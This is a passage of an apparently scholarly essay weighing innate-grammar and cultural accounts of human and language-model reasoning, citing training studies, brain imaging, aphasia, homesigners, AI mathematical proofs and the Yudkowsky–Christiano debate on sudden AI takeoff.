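Reasoning about other minds also comes late in training. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave models stories like that of Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one, and the question is where Maxi will look. OLMo 2, another open model, scored above 80% on grammar within 25 billion training tokens but needed at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on these stories.

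Even success on such stories can partly reflect how people use the word "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models, comparing questions about where a character "thinks" an object is with questions about where the character "goes" to get it. With "thinks", the models did better when the character had not seen the object being moved, but worse when the character had seen it. People often use "thinks" when someone may be wrong, and the models had apparently learned to associate the word with mistaken beliefs.

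Some phrases, such as "let alone", show the same order within grammar itself. If someone cannot lift a chair, let alone a piano, the piano must be harder to lift. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models learned the form of such phrases before their meaning, and that general grammar scores levelled off before the models began to do better than chance on these phrases. But scores on a test of simple conceptual knowledge also levelled off early, so models do not learn all their grammar first and everything else later.

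Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, added two tests relevant to Merge. One asked OLMo 2 to tell correct sums from incorrect ones, such as 36 × 41 = 1476 from 36 × 41 = 1486. The other asked it to tell properly nested strings of 32 brackets from strings with an error. Neither ability developed in step with grammar. If the network had acquired a general operation for nesting by learning English, its performance on brackets should have improved at about the same time as its grammar. But it may have had such an operation and been unable to apply it to brackets, since long strings of them are rare in ordinary text.

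These results suggest that grammar alone is not enough for reasoning, though reasoning might still require it. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) found that the more structural information a model had learned, the better it did on complex reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence that reasoning depends on structural information, because most abilities improve as training continues. The comparison between benchmarks is also imperfect. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that even untrained networks beat chance on the grammar benchmarks, but not on the others, so part of a model's grammar score probably reflects something simpler than grammar, such as sentence length.

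### Separate machinery inside the models

A model could learn grammar early and then reuse the same machinery for reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for signs of this in five models. For each of ten tasks, half of them grammatical, they identified a "circuit", a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. To check a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects, for example, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still continued with "are", the circuit was enough for the task.

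The circuits for grammar overlapped little with those for reasoning and knowledge. They also overlapped little with one another, which fits poorly with the view that the models' grammar rests on a single operation like Merge. However, when Hanna and colleagues measured how well one task's circuit performed another task, grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning and knowledge tasks.

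Experiments that disable parts of a model give similar results. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi et al. (2025) identified the units in several models that responded most selectively to language. Disabling the most selective 1% of a model's units disrupted its ability to predict words. Disabling units chosen for their response to demanding problems harmed mathematical reasoning in some models but not in others. Arithmetic may not rest on any general procedure. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) cites evidence that models often do sums with a collection of rules of thumb, which we would not expect if learning grammar were enough to produce arithmetic.

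### The brain's language network

The human brain separates language from reasoning more clearly. The language network is a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words, such as "blunker". The network responds most to sentences, less to lists of real words and least to lists of made-up ones, which suggests that it handles both grammar and the meanings of words.

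*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on the brain's language network. This network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, work through logic problems, read computer code or reason about other people's beliefs. The "multiple demand network", which responds to difficult problems of many kinds, does much of this work. A third network responds when people think about other minds.

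In 2009, Martin Monti, Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson scanned people's brains while they judged whether one statement followed from another. Some inferences depended on "if", "or" and "not", while others depended only on rearranging a sentence, as when "X gave Y to Z" becomes "It was Y that X gave to Z". Rearranging sentences engaged the brain's language areas, but logical inference mostly engaged other areas, even though people had to read both kinds of problem.

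The language network also resembles language models mainly in its handling of form. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used OLMo 2's internal activity to predict the average brain activity of 49 English speakers as they listened to *The Little Prince*. Early in training, the predictions were about equally good for both hemispheres, but they became better for the left when the model's grammar improved. This change did not match the model's progress in science, mathematics or common sense. The pattern was similar for French and Chinese listeners.

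Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. For instance, the language network shows some activity when people look at pictures of events, yet people with severe damage to that network can judge such pictures as well as anyone else. Studies of brain damage therefore give more direct evidence. In 2018, Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage in different parts of the brain. Damage to the multiple demand network predicted how much a patient's ability to solve new problems had declined. Damage to the language network did not predict this decline, but it did predict how badly patients did when asked to produce words quickly.

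### People who have lost their language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with the most severe form may be able to say or understand only a few words. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 on three men with large injuries to the left hemisphere and very poor grammar. All three could still do basic arithmetic and solve problems with brackets, which require working out one part of an expression before using the result in another.

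This counts against Chomsky's suggestion that arithmetic is a by-product of the operation behind grammar, at least if every calculation needs that operation. The men could use nested structure in numbers even though they had trouble using it in sentences. Other patients with severe aphasia can play chess, reason about cause and effect, or follow what one person believes about another person's beliefs.

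Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which other people with aphasia had trouble with nonverbal reasoning, and with noticing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so a stroke often damages both. Group averages therefore cannot show whether losing language itself impairs reasoning. The few people who reason normally with almost no language are better evidence, because they show that such reasoning is possible, although all of them had used language for decades before their injury.

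The opposite cases are less persuasive. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability but leaves language close to typical. They conclude that intact language does not guarantee intact reasoning. That conclusion is reasonable, but people with Williams syndrome still reason far more flexibly than any ape, and the innate account does not imply that everyone with grammar is equally clever.

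Defenders of Merge can also argue that aphasia destroys the means of turning thoughts into words but leaves the inner language intact. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull (2024) argues that language creates thoughts and is primarily for communicating with oneself. Fedorenko and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that the language network responds to speech, writing and sign, both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. The network therefore seems to hold the abstract grammar Chomsky has in mind, not just the machinery of speech.

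The reply remains possible if Merge also operates elsewhere. But if Merge operates in the areas that handle arithmetic and logic, and still works when grammar is lost, it is not specific to language. That would be closer to Dehaene's view that several systems of structured thought exist side by side.

### People who grew up without a conventional language

Adults with aphasia cannot show whether they needed language to develop their abilities in the first place. Deaf people who grew up without a usable language provide better evidence. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. They had jobs, used money and lived among others who counted, but had no conventional number words. They used their fingers to communicate about quantities, and were accurate for sets of up to three. For larger sets, they often held up the wrong number of fingers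 and often made mistakes when asked to lay out a set to match one they saw, though their answers were usually close.

Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson reported in 2008 that the language of the Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, has no word for any exact number, not even "one". Pirahã speakers could still match a visible row of objects exactly by pairing each object with one of their own, but they made errors when the row was hidden and they had to remember it. A later team found errors even when the row stayed in view, so the matching result is open to doubt. If it holds, people can grasp that two sets are exactly equal without number words, but need the words to remember an exact quantity.

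Homesigners also have difficulty reasoning about other people's beliefs. In 2017, Deanna Gagne and Coppola found that adult homesigners could work out what someone else could see and understood that a photograph does not change when the scene does. But they failed tests about false beliefs, even when the tests required almost no language. Signers from the first group to attend the new school in Managua did better, as did hearing people with little schooling, although some in both groups failed.

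Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas came closer to showing cause and effect in a study of the school's former pupils. They found that older signers, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers who had more. When the researchers returned about two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs, and their scores had risen. The groups were small and other things may have changed in the signers' lives, but the older signers' lower scores at first cannot be explained by less experience of watching people, since they had more years of it than the younger signers.

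### What the human evidence settles

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language and thought may use separate brain areas in adults without having developed separately. They argue that as people become expert in a language, their handling of sounds and grammar becomes specialised and separates from other kinds of thinking. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes much the same objection to Mahowald and colleagues.

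Fedorenko and colleagues give two answers. First, the separation already seems to be present in young children, including at about age four. Second, people deprived of language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute much of the harm from language deprivation to lost information, because children learn most of what others know through language.

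The first answer is weak, because a four-year-old has already been learning words for about three years. The second is stronger, but it doesn't explain away the results on number and belief. Homesigners see other people handle exact quantities every day but don't learn to do so themselves. Most likely, people need certain words to develop some abilities but can later use those abilities without the brain's language areas. Learning arithmetic, for example, seems to require number words or other counting symbols, but doing it does not require grammar.

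Lupyan and colleagues also cite experiments that directly changed the role of language. People learn a category more easily when it has a name, and learn rules less easily when a second task interferes with their use of words. Language models provide a rough parallel, since many solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, with no extra training on pictures or other nonverbal material. These results suggest that language can help with thinking long after someone has learned it, even where it is not strictly necessary.

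None of this supports the innate account. On that account, homesigners have Merge as well as human senses and human company. They lack a vocabulary developed by earlier generations, and without it they do not arrive at exact numbers above three. Lupyan's best evidence therefore shows the importance of learned words rather than inborn grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues also cannot use the homesigners' successes against Chomsky, because he could credit those successes to Merge. The evidence against him comes from aphasia and brain scans.

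The two sides also disagree about what language seems designed for. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. By their count, the distances between related words in "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas" add up to 13 in English. The total would be 15 with Japanese word order and 22 with one rare order that mixes the two. They also argue that ambiguity is useful in communication, because listeners can fill in what speakers leave out, whereas thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the person who has them.

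This weakens Chomsky's claim that language is badly designed for communication. It counts less against the idea that Merge serves thought, because Chomsky assigns word order to externalization, which everyone agrees must suit speakers and listeners.

### A dilemma for the innate account

Evidence from language models is a problem for the innate account whether or not the models have grammar in the relevant sense. If they do, GPT-2 had most of it and could barely reason, so grammar did not bring general thought. If they don't, today's strongest models reason well about mathematics, programming and medicine without it, so general thought does not need grammar.

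Bolhuis and colleagues would choose the second description, because they think fluency is not the same as Merge. The evidence is mixed. The lack of a common circuit for grammar supports their view, as does small models' trouble with yes/no questions. But Mahowald and colleagues describe models that make a verb agree with its subject across several intervening words, even in nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair". When researchers altered the relevant activity inside a network, its choice of verb changed accordingly. Models clearly track some structure, but nobody has shown that they can do so however deep the structure goes.

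The reply is plausible for GPT-2 and removes it as a counterexample. But it makes the strongest models a bigger problem, because they must reason without Merge. Defenders could deny that this is real reasoning. Rothschild sets aside whether models have intentions or other mental states and asks only whether they draw sensible inferences across many subjects. The strongest models do, so they reason by that standard. A stricter standard would have to avoid building Merge into the definition of thought.

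Another way to keep the link between grammar and general thought is to say that weak models lack Merge and strong ones have acquired it, though Merge would then no longer have to be innate. This is a serious possibility, because GPT-5.4 handles difficult constructions that small models get wrong. If it is right, a model's reasoning should improve generally as it masters the hardest constructions. BLiMP is too easy to show whether this happens. Existing studies offer the idea little support, since simple conceptual knowledge levelled off early in the models tested, while reasoning about false beliefs took hundreds of billions of training tokens to develop. A proper test would track performance on both rare constructions and unfamiliar problems through the same training run.

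Defenders can also point out that GPT-2 was not much like an early human. In their account, Merge appeared in an ape that already had concepts of objects, places and other animals. GPT-2 had only text, so it may have had the means to combine concepts but too few concepts to combine. This is the best answer to the objection that grammar was not enough, and it makes GPT-2 much weaker evidence against their account. But it also means that giving a machine grammar need not make it think, so the account loses its simplest prediction about AI. Nor does it explain why homesigners, who have human concepts and, on this account, Merge, do not develop exact numbers on their own.

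The remaining reply is that the strong models may have borrowed their reasoning, since they learned from text written by people who had Merge. That would explain how a system without Merge can appear to think, but it leaves open whether such a system could have produced the ideas itself. Finding out how much the models borrow would require examining their training text. But even if they borrow nearly everything, accepting this reply means conceding that a learner can acquire general thinking from others without Merge, the operation that was supposed to make it possible. This is close to the cultural account of how children learn to think.

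## Whether general ability in language models comes from absorbed culture

Language models were the first AI systems to reason passably about almost any subject, and also the first trained on a large share of what people have written down. According to the cultural account, this training helps explain the ability, because the text records people's discoveries.

### Words as ready-made discoveries

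Lupyan and colleagues extend their view of words from people to machines. Words such as "debt" or "fever" stand for categories that somebody once had to notice, and a network that learns to predict text learns thousands of these categories without having to discover them itself. They conclude that a powerful enough network, given enough text, learns a compressed model of the world as humans see it.

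Some evidence concerns things many psychologists thought nobody could learn from text. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to judge how similar colours, sounds and tastes are. The answers correlated with people's, and those for colour reproduced the colour wheel. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that a method based on GPT-4 could tell, from the names alone, which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other. It was right about 97% of the time, but they also found signs that the model had memorised part of the dataset, so the figure is probably too high. Either way, the model had no measurements from which to discover causes, so it was using what people had already found out, as the cultural account would predict.

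Rothschild offers a reason why text should teach a network more than other data does. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million. Most of the extra detail is useless to someone who only wants to know about the bicycle. A network trained on video has to learn which details are worth representing, whereas people have already done much of that selection when they write text.

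Rothschild argued in 2024 that only systems trained on language reasoned well across many subjects because they had absorbed human culture through it. A revision in May 2026 kept the argument, although by then there were "world models" such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns from video. The claim would be refuted if a system that had learned no language could master unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. So far, the comparison between systems trained on language and those trained without it is uncontrolled, because they differ in size and purpose as well as in data.

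Rothschild adds that the benefit comes from the information in the text, not from the language alone. GPT-2, after all, used ordinary English words but could barely reason.

### Technologies and imitators

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same observation but draws a more deflationary conclusion. It compares large models to print, libraries and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, without any understanding of the economy. A language model condenses text in a similar way, so someone who asks it for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

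They argue that intelligent agents also act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but do not expect larger versions of current designs to do so.

In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik made the more testable claim that models imitate well but innovate poorly. One of their problems was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but the teapot is more useful here because it has a round base to trace. Asked which object went best with a compass, both people and models tended to choose the ruler. Asked to draw the circle, children aged three to seven and adults mostly chose the teapot, but the models did so less reliably. The puzzles have now been in print for three years, so a current model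 may have seen them in training, and its success on them would prove little.

These claims are different but easy to confuse. Lupyan and colleagues explain where a model's ability comes from, Farrell and colleagues say what kind of thing a model is, and Yiu and colleagues say what it cannot do. A model could get all its concepts from human culture and still invent something with them, as mathematicians do. Evidence of invention would therefore count against Yiu and colleagues, and to some extent against Farrell and colleagues, but not against Lupyan's theory. To test that theory, researchers would need to change the text models are trained on.

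### Tracing and changing the text

In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues studied which training documents influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. They examined five million training documents and estimated how the probability of each answer would have changed if a given document had counted slightly more in training. For factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one.

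For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, however, the influential documents almost never contained the answers. The same documents tended to matter for many problems of the same type, and they often demonstrated a method, sometimes in computer code. The models seem to have learned a procedure from people who explained it, much as a pupil would. But five million documents are a small part of the training text, so some answers may have been elsewhere in it.

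Computer code is a useful test because it spells out procedures step by step. Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen trained models of the same design on data with different shares of code. More code improved the models' arithmetic but could lower their scores on tests of grammar and general knowledge. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding code also improved reasoning in ordinary language, by up to 8.2% relative to models trained on text alone.

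If grammar were the source of reasoning, a change that harms grammar should not improve arithmetic. A defender of the innate account could reasonably reply that code is full of phrases nested inside phrases, more strictly so than English, and that models may therefore learn something like Merge better from code.

The quality of the explanations in the training text matters too. In 2023, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft trained small models to program. A model trained on unselected Python code solved about 12% of the problems in a standard test, and more training did not help. A model trained on a selection of the most instructive code solved about 18%, and adding textbook-like passages raised this to 20%. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, wrote those passages, so the last gain may partly reflect knowledge GPT-3.5 had absorbed from far more text.

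### Models that stop in 1930

Training a model only on text from before a certain date removes whole fields of knowledge at once. Researchers have built such models in several languages, including classical Chinese up to 1840 in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) and Polish from before 1918 in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. The model showed reasonable language understanding, so a model can reach that level without text from the modern web.

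*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) makes a more informative comparison, between two models with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Talkie, which has 13 billion weights, learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and its "modern twin" learned from web text. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy.

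Poor scanning may explain some of the rest. In separate experiments, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on old text, with no mention of digital computers, could learn to program from a few examples. They gave each model several short Python functions, then a new problem and 100 attempts to solve it. These models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though the larger ones did slightly better. Their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which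 suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

This pattern fits the cultural account, because models with a similar command of language had very different abilities in a field that developed after 1930. But it is weak evidence, since almost any theory predicts that a learner with no experience of programming will be bad at it. How quickly talkie learns to program would be more revealing. The first programmers also grew up without computers and learned from manuals and practice. If talkie could not learn as they did from the same materials, the difference would lie in the learner, not in the culture it had absorbed.

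Keeping later information out of the training text is also difficult. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, presumably because some documents were misdated or included a later editor's introduction.

### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder version of this experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ["Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"]). Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis intends this as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he expects within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. The experiment would also test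 whether a machine that has absorbed a culture can extend it as far as an exceptional person did.

Early attempts have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it some of the observations that led to modern physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Zhang Jiaxin reports that it more often imitated the language of its sources without capturing how the phenomena were related.

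In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that such failures are built into the design of language models. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction infers a rule from many cases, deduction works out what a rule implies, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's axioms, because deduction starts from them.

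ifanr's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026) describes one of Einstein's thought experiments. A passenger in a windowless lift accelerating through space drops an apple. It falls to the floor just as it would on Earth, so the passenger cannot tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy thinks that a machine would need a simulated physical world to take this kind of step, and that text is not enough.

Hla's results give this argument little support. His model failed even when he described the lift to it, so its problem went beyond failing to imagine the lift. It may have been too weak. Levine and colleagues estimate that the English text available from before 1931 comes to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. That is far less than Llama 3 had, and the supply from before 1911 must be smaller. If a model trained on it failed Hassabis's test, the cause might be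 a lack of creativity or just a lack of text, though Einstein managed with a tiny fraction of that text.

A success would also need careful interpretation, because anyone who shows a model the photoelectric effect already knows the puzzle is worth pursuing, and choosing it was a large part of the original achievement.

The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping that it would find the law of gravity. It produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. This result shows the limits of prediction as a way to discover physical laws. It is weaker evidence about absorbed culture, because the model had no earlier physics to draw on, while Newton had Kepler's laws.

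### People wrote all of it

None of these experiments can show that culture would have been enough without an inborn language faculty, because the people who wrote the training text may have had one. If they did, it shaped their sentences, their arguments and perhaps the categories in their vocabulary. A model's success in learning from that text does not show that creatures without the faculty could have produced it.

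Rothschild raises a similar problem about concepts. Infants and other animals already distinguish objects, agents and causes, so the words for them may reflect distinctions that evolution supplied. A model trained on text gets these distinctions ready-made, whether they came from evolution or culture. Training it on different text does not remove the problem, because people writing in 1840 and people writing on the web today would share any distinctions that evolution supplied.

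Training models on data that nobody wrote can help test whether their ability depends on absorbed culture. In 2024, Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained small models on patterns from cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Models trained on complex patterns later did better at reasoning puzzles and at predicting chess moves than those trained on very simple ones. Some useful structure can therefore come from data without human authors, but the tasks were narrow and the models were far from general ability.

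The confound does not favour the innate account either. If early humans had built up language and reasoning through culture alone, their descendants could have written the same books, so we cannot work out which history is right from what a model learns from them. We can at least test whether the model only repeats the writers' thoughts by looking at what it does beyond the books.

### New mathematics

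Open problems in mathematics are a clean test, because their proofs cannot have been in the training text. Three results from 2026 are especially relevant.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, as it does in a well-chosen grid. The disproof shows that it can grow faster in other arrangements. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

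By July, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had helped a mathematician refute the Jacobian conjecture, which ifanr describes as 87 years old. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

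*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A ten-by-ten table gives more than 3.6 million such products. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant without working through every product, in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the table's size. The companies' AI systems proved that no method using only addition and multiplication can do this for the permanent. The proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, so no single example could establish the result.

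These results refute the claim that language models can only imitate. They also partly answer the suggestion that models borrow their reasoning from people, because no one had reached these conclusions before. The models may still have borrowed most of their methods. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan calls the unit distance disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced new, small-scale abstractions, but adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and was not a leap like Einstein's.

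Language models do recombine old ideas, but so does most human innovation, as Henrich and Muthukrishna argue. A supporter of the cultural account who accepts this cannot dismiss recombination by a machine as imitation. Farrell and colleagues themselves expected models to reveal connections in human knowledge that no individual had seen.

According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which also covers that month's machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. This limits what the results show about choosing goals. But many doctoral students also get their problem and a first idea from a supervisor, and we don't regard their theorems as imitations.

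Zahavy's argument holds up better, since all three results answer questions that mathematicians had already stated, within existing axioms, but the results still involve more than deduction. The Jacobian counterexample did not follow mechanically from anything, so someone or something had to propose it before anyone could check it.

### What practice adds to reading

Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people write, including their mistakes. If 90% of the people who write about a problem give the same wrong answer, and nothing in the text distinguishes the more reliable writers, the model minimises its average penalty by giving that answer a probability of 90%.

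Training by trial and checking instead rewards attempts that succeed. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. If each round doubled the odds of the right answer, seven rounds would raise them from 1:9 to 128:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 93%, without anyone writing a better answer for the model to copy.

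In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned mainly by predicting text and trained it further by having it attempt problems and checking its answers, without first showing it examples of worked reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

But the method depends on occasional success. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds only once in a billion, the chance falls to about one in a million, so there is almost never a success to reward. Absorbing human text makes the first successes likely enough for practice to work.

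Researchers disagree about whether practice creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way did better on their first attempt, but that the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. In reply, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer, and it solved some problems that the original never did. The 2026 proofs support Liu's side, though only indirectly. It is hard to believe that a model trained only to predict text would have proved VP ≠ VNP in any practical number of attempts.

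The cultural account can explain all this fairly easily, because cumulative culture has always required invention as well as copying. In Henrich's model, ordinary copying loses skill, and progress depends on learners whose results vary and who can recognise the best one. Here, repeated attempts supply the variation, and the checker identifies the best result. The checker is also a cultural product, since Lean, the proof-checking language behind several of these results, comes with a large library of mathematics that people wrote for it by hand.

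In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and beat the strongest existing programs. Culture contributed little more than the rules. If a network trained on no human text became generally able in the same way, the cultural account of machine ability would be wrong. So far this method has worked only where a program can easily distinguish success from failure, which no program can do for a history essay. If the cultural account is right, models should go furthest beyond their training text in subjects like mathematics and programming, and stay closest to it where success is hard to check.

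### Why so much reading once did so little

The history of language models also supports an argument against the cultural account. By 2023, GPT-4 had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it made elementary mistakes and had made no notable discoveries. That year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a person who had memorised that much would surely have noticed some connection that led to a discovery. If accumulated knowledge is what separates us from chimpanzees, a system that had absorbed most of the recorded part of it should have outdone us. According to this argument, its failure to do so shows that culture matters less than Henrich and Heyes suppose, and that individual brains matter more.

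One reply is that written records leave out much of culture. Scientists rarely publish failed attempts, and they learn which problems are worth years of work partly from colleagues who tell them when an idea is bad.

Another reply is that a model can store a fact without being able to use it. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. In that sense, early models had absorbed less than they were trained on, but this reply also needs an independent measure of absorption.

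The stock of human writing was much the same in 2026 as in 2023, so it cannot explain most of the improvement in language models since then. Developers also used more computation, changed their networks and added far more practice. This supports the critics on one point, that the quality of the learner and its chances to test its ideas matter a great deal. Any version of the cultural account that treats individual minds as little more than containers for culture is therefore too strong.

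The improvement does not support the innate account, because the early models already had fluent grammar. It also does not show that culture contributes little, since a network trained on no text would have had almost no successes to learn from. To measure the contributions of culture and practice, researchers could give talkie and its modern twin the same course of trial and checking on problems from a field absent from both models' training text. If talkie caught up, practice could make up for almost a century of missing culture. If the gap remained, the twin would have gained something from modern text that practice could not easily replace.

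## What each account implies for a single threshold in AI progress

The best-known argument for a sudden AI takeoff starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a few small changes to an ape's brain led to science and spaceflight, and that a small change to an AI could have equally large effects. How far this argument applies to AI depends on whether those changes gave humans a new mental operation or a better way to share knowledge.

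### The argument from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument at length. Yudkowsky notes that natural selection works by adding genes, and cannot have added very many since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. It favoured ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes, carrying water and outwitting one another. People with much the same brains later built nuclear power plants, although selection had never favoured skill in metallurgy or nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to the design of a mind open up many fields at once. AI developers could come across such a change too.

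The last system before the jump may therefore look unimpressive. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology, but none has travelled even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He therefore rejects the intuition that before an AI transforms the world, a slightly weaker one must transform it somewhat less.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of brains. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging them once the benefit of a further increase no longer outweighs the extra energy used. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for some three million years. He takes this as evidence that extra brain tissue became more valuable over time, presumably because the wiring improved. If Henrich is right that a growing stock of knowledge favoured bigger brains, extra brain tissue became more valuable partly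 because of that stock, and a machine trained on a fixed body of text need not show the same rising returns.

Greater size alone is unlikely to take AI across a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross one, since human brains are about that much larger than chimpanzee brains. But they also note that AI grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five fourfold increases. The models improved enormously, but none gained a lead over the others comparable to that of humans over other apes. This rules out only the crudest version of the argument, because weights are not equivalent to neurons.

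*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) objects to placing chimpanzees and humans on a single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can apparently beat them at some video games, including ones set in complex mazes. According to Vinding, the main mental differences are in language, a strong orientation towards social learning, and cooperation within groups. If people became more capable mainly by learning from one another, whole populations made that jump in ability over many generations, so it is a poor guide to how much a single change could improve an AI system.

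### What natural selection favoured

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had replied to the chimpanzee argument in 2018. He argued that chimpanzees do not depend on technology or science to survive, so natural selection did little to make them better at either, and simple improvements could go unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from sharing what they know even if their group gains a great deal. Once conditions changed and selection favored these skills, they could improve very quickly. Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so he expected them to adopt each improvement as it became available and AI's usefulness to rise without a jump.

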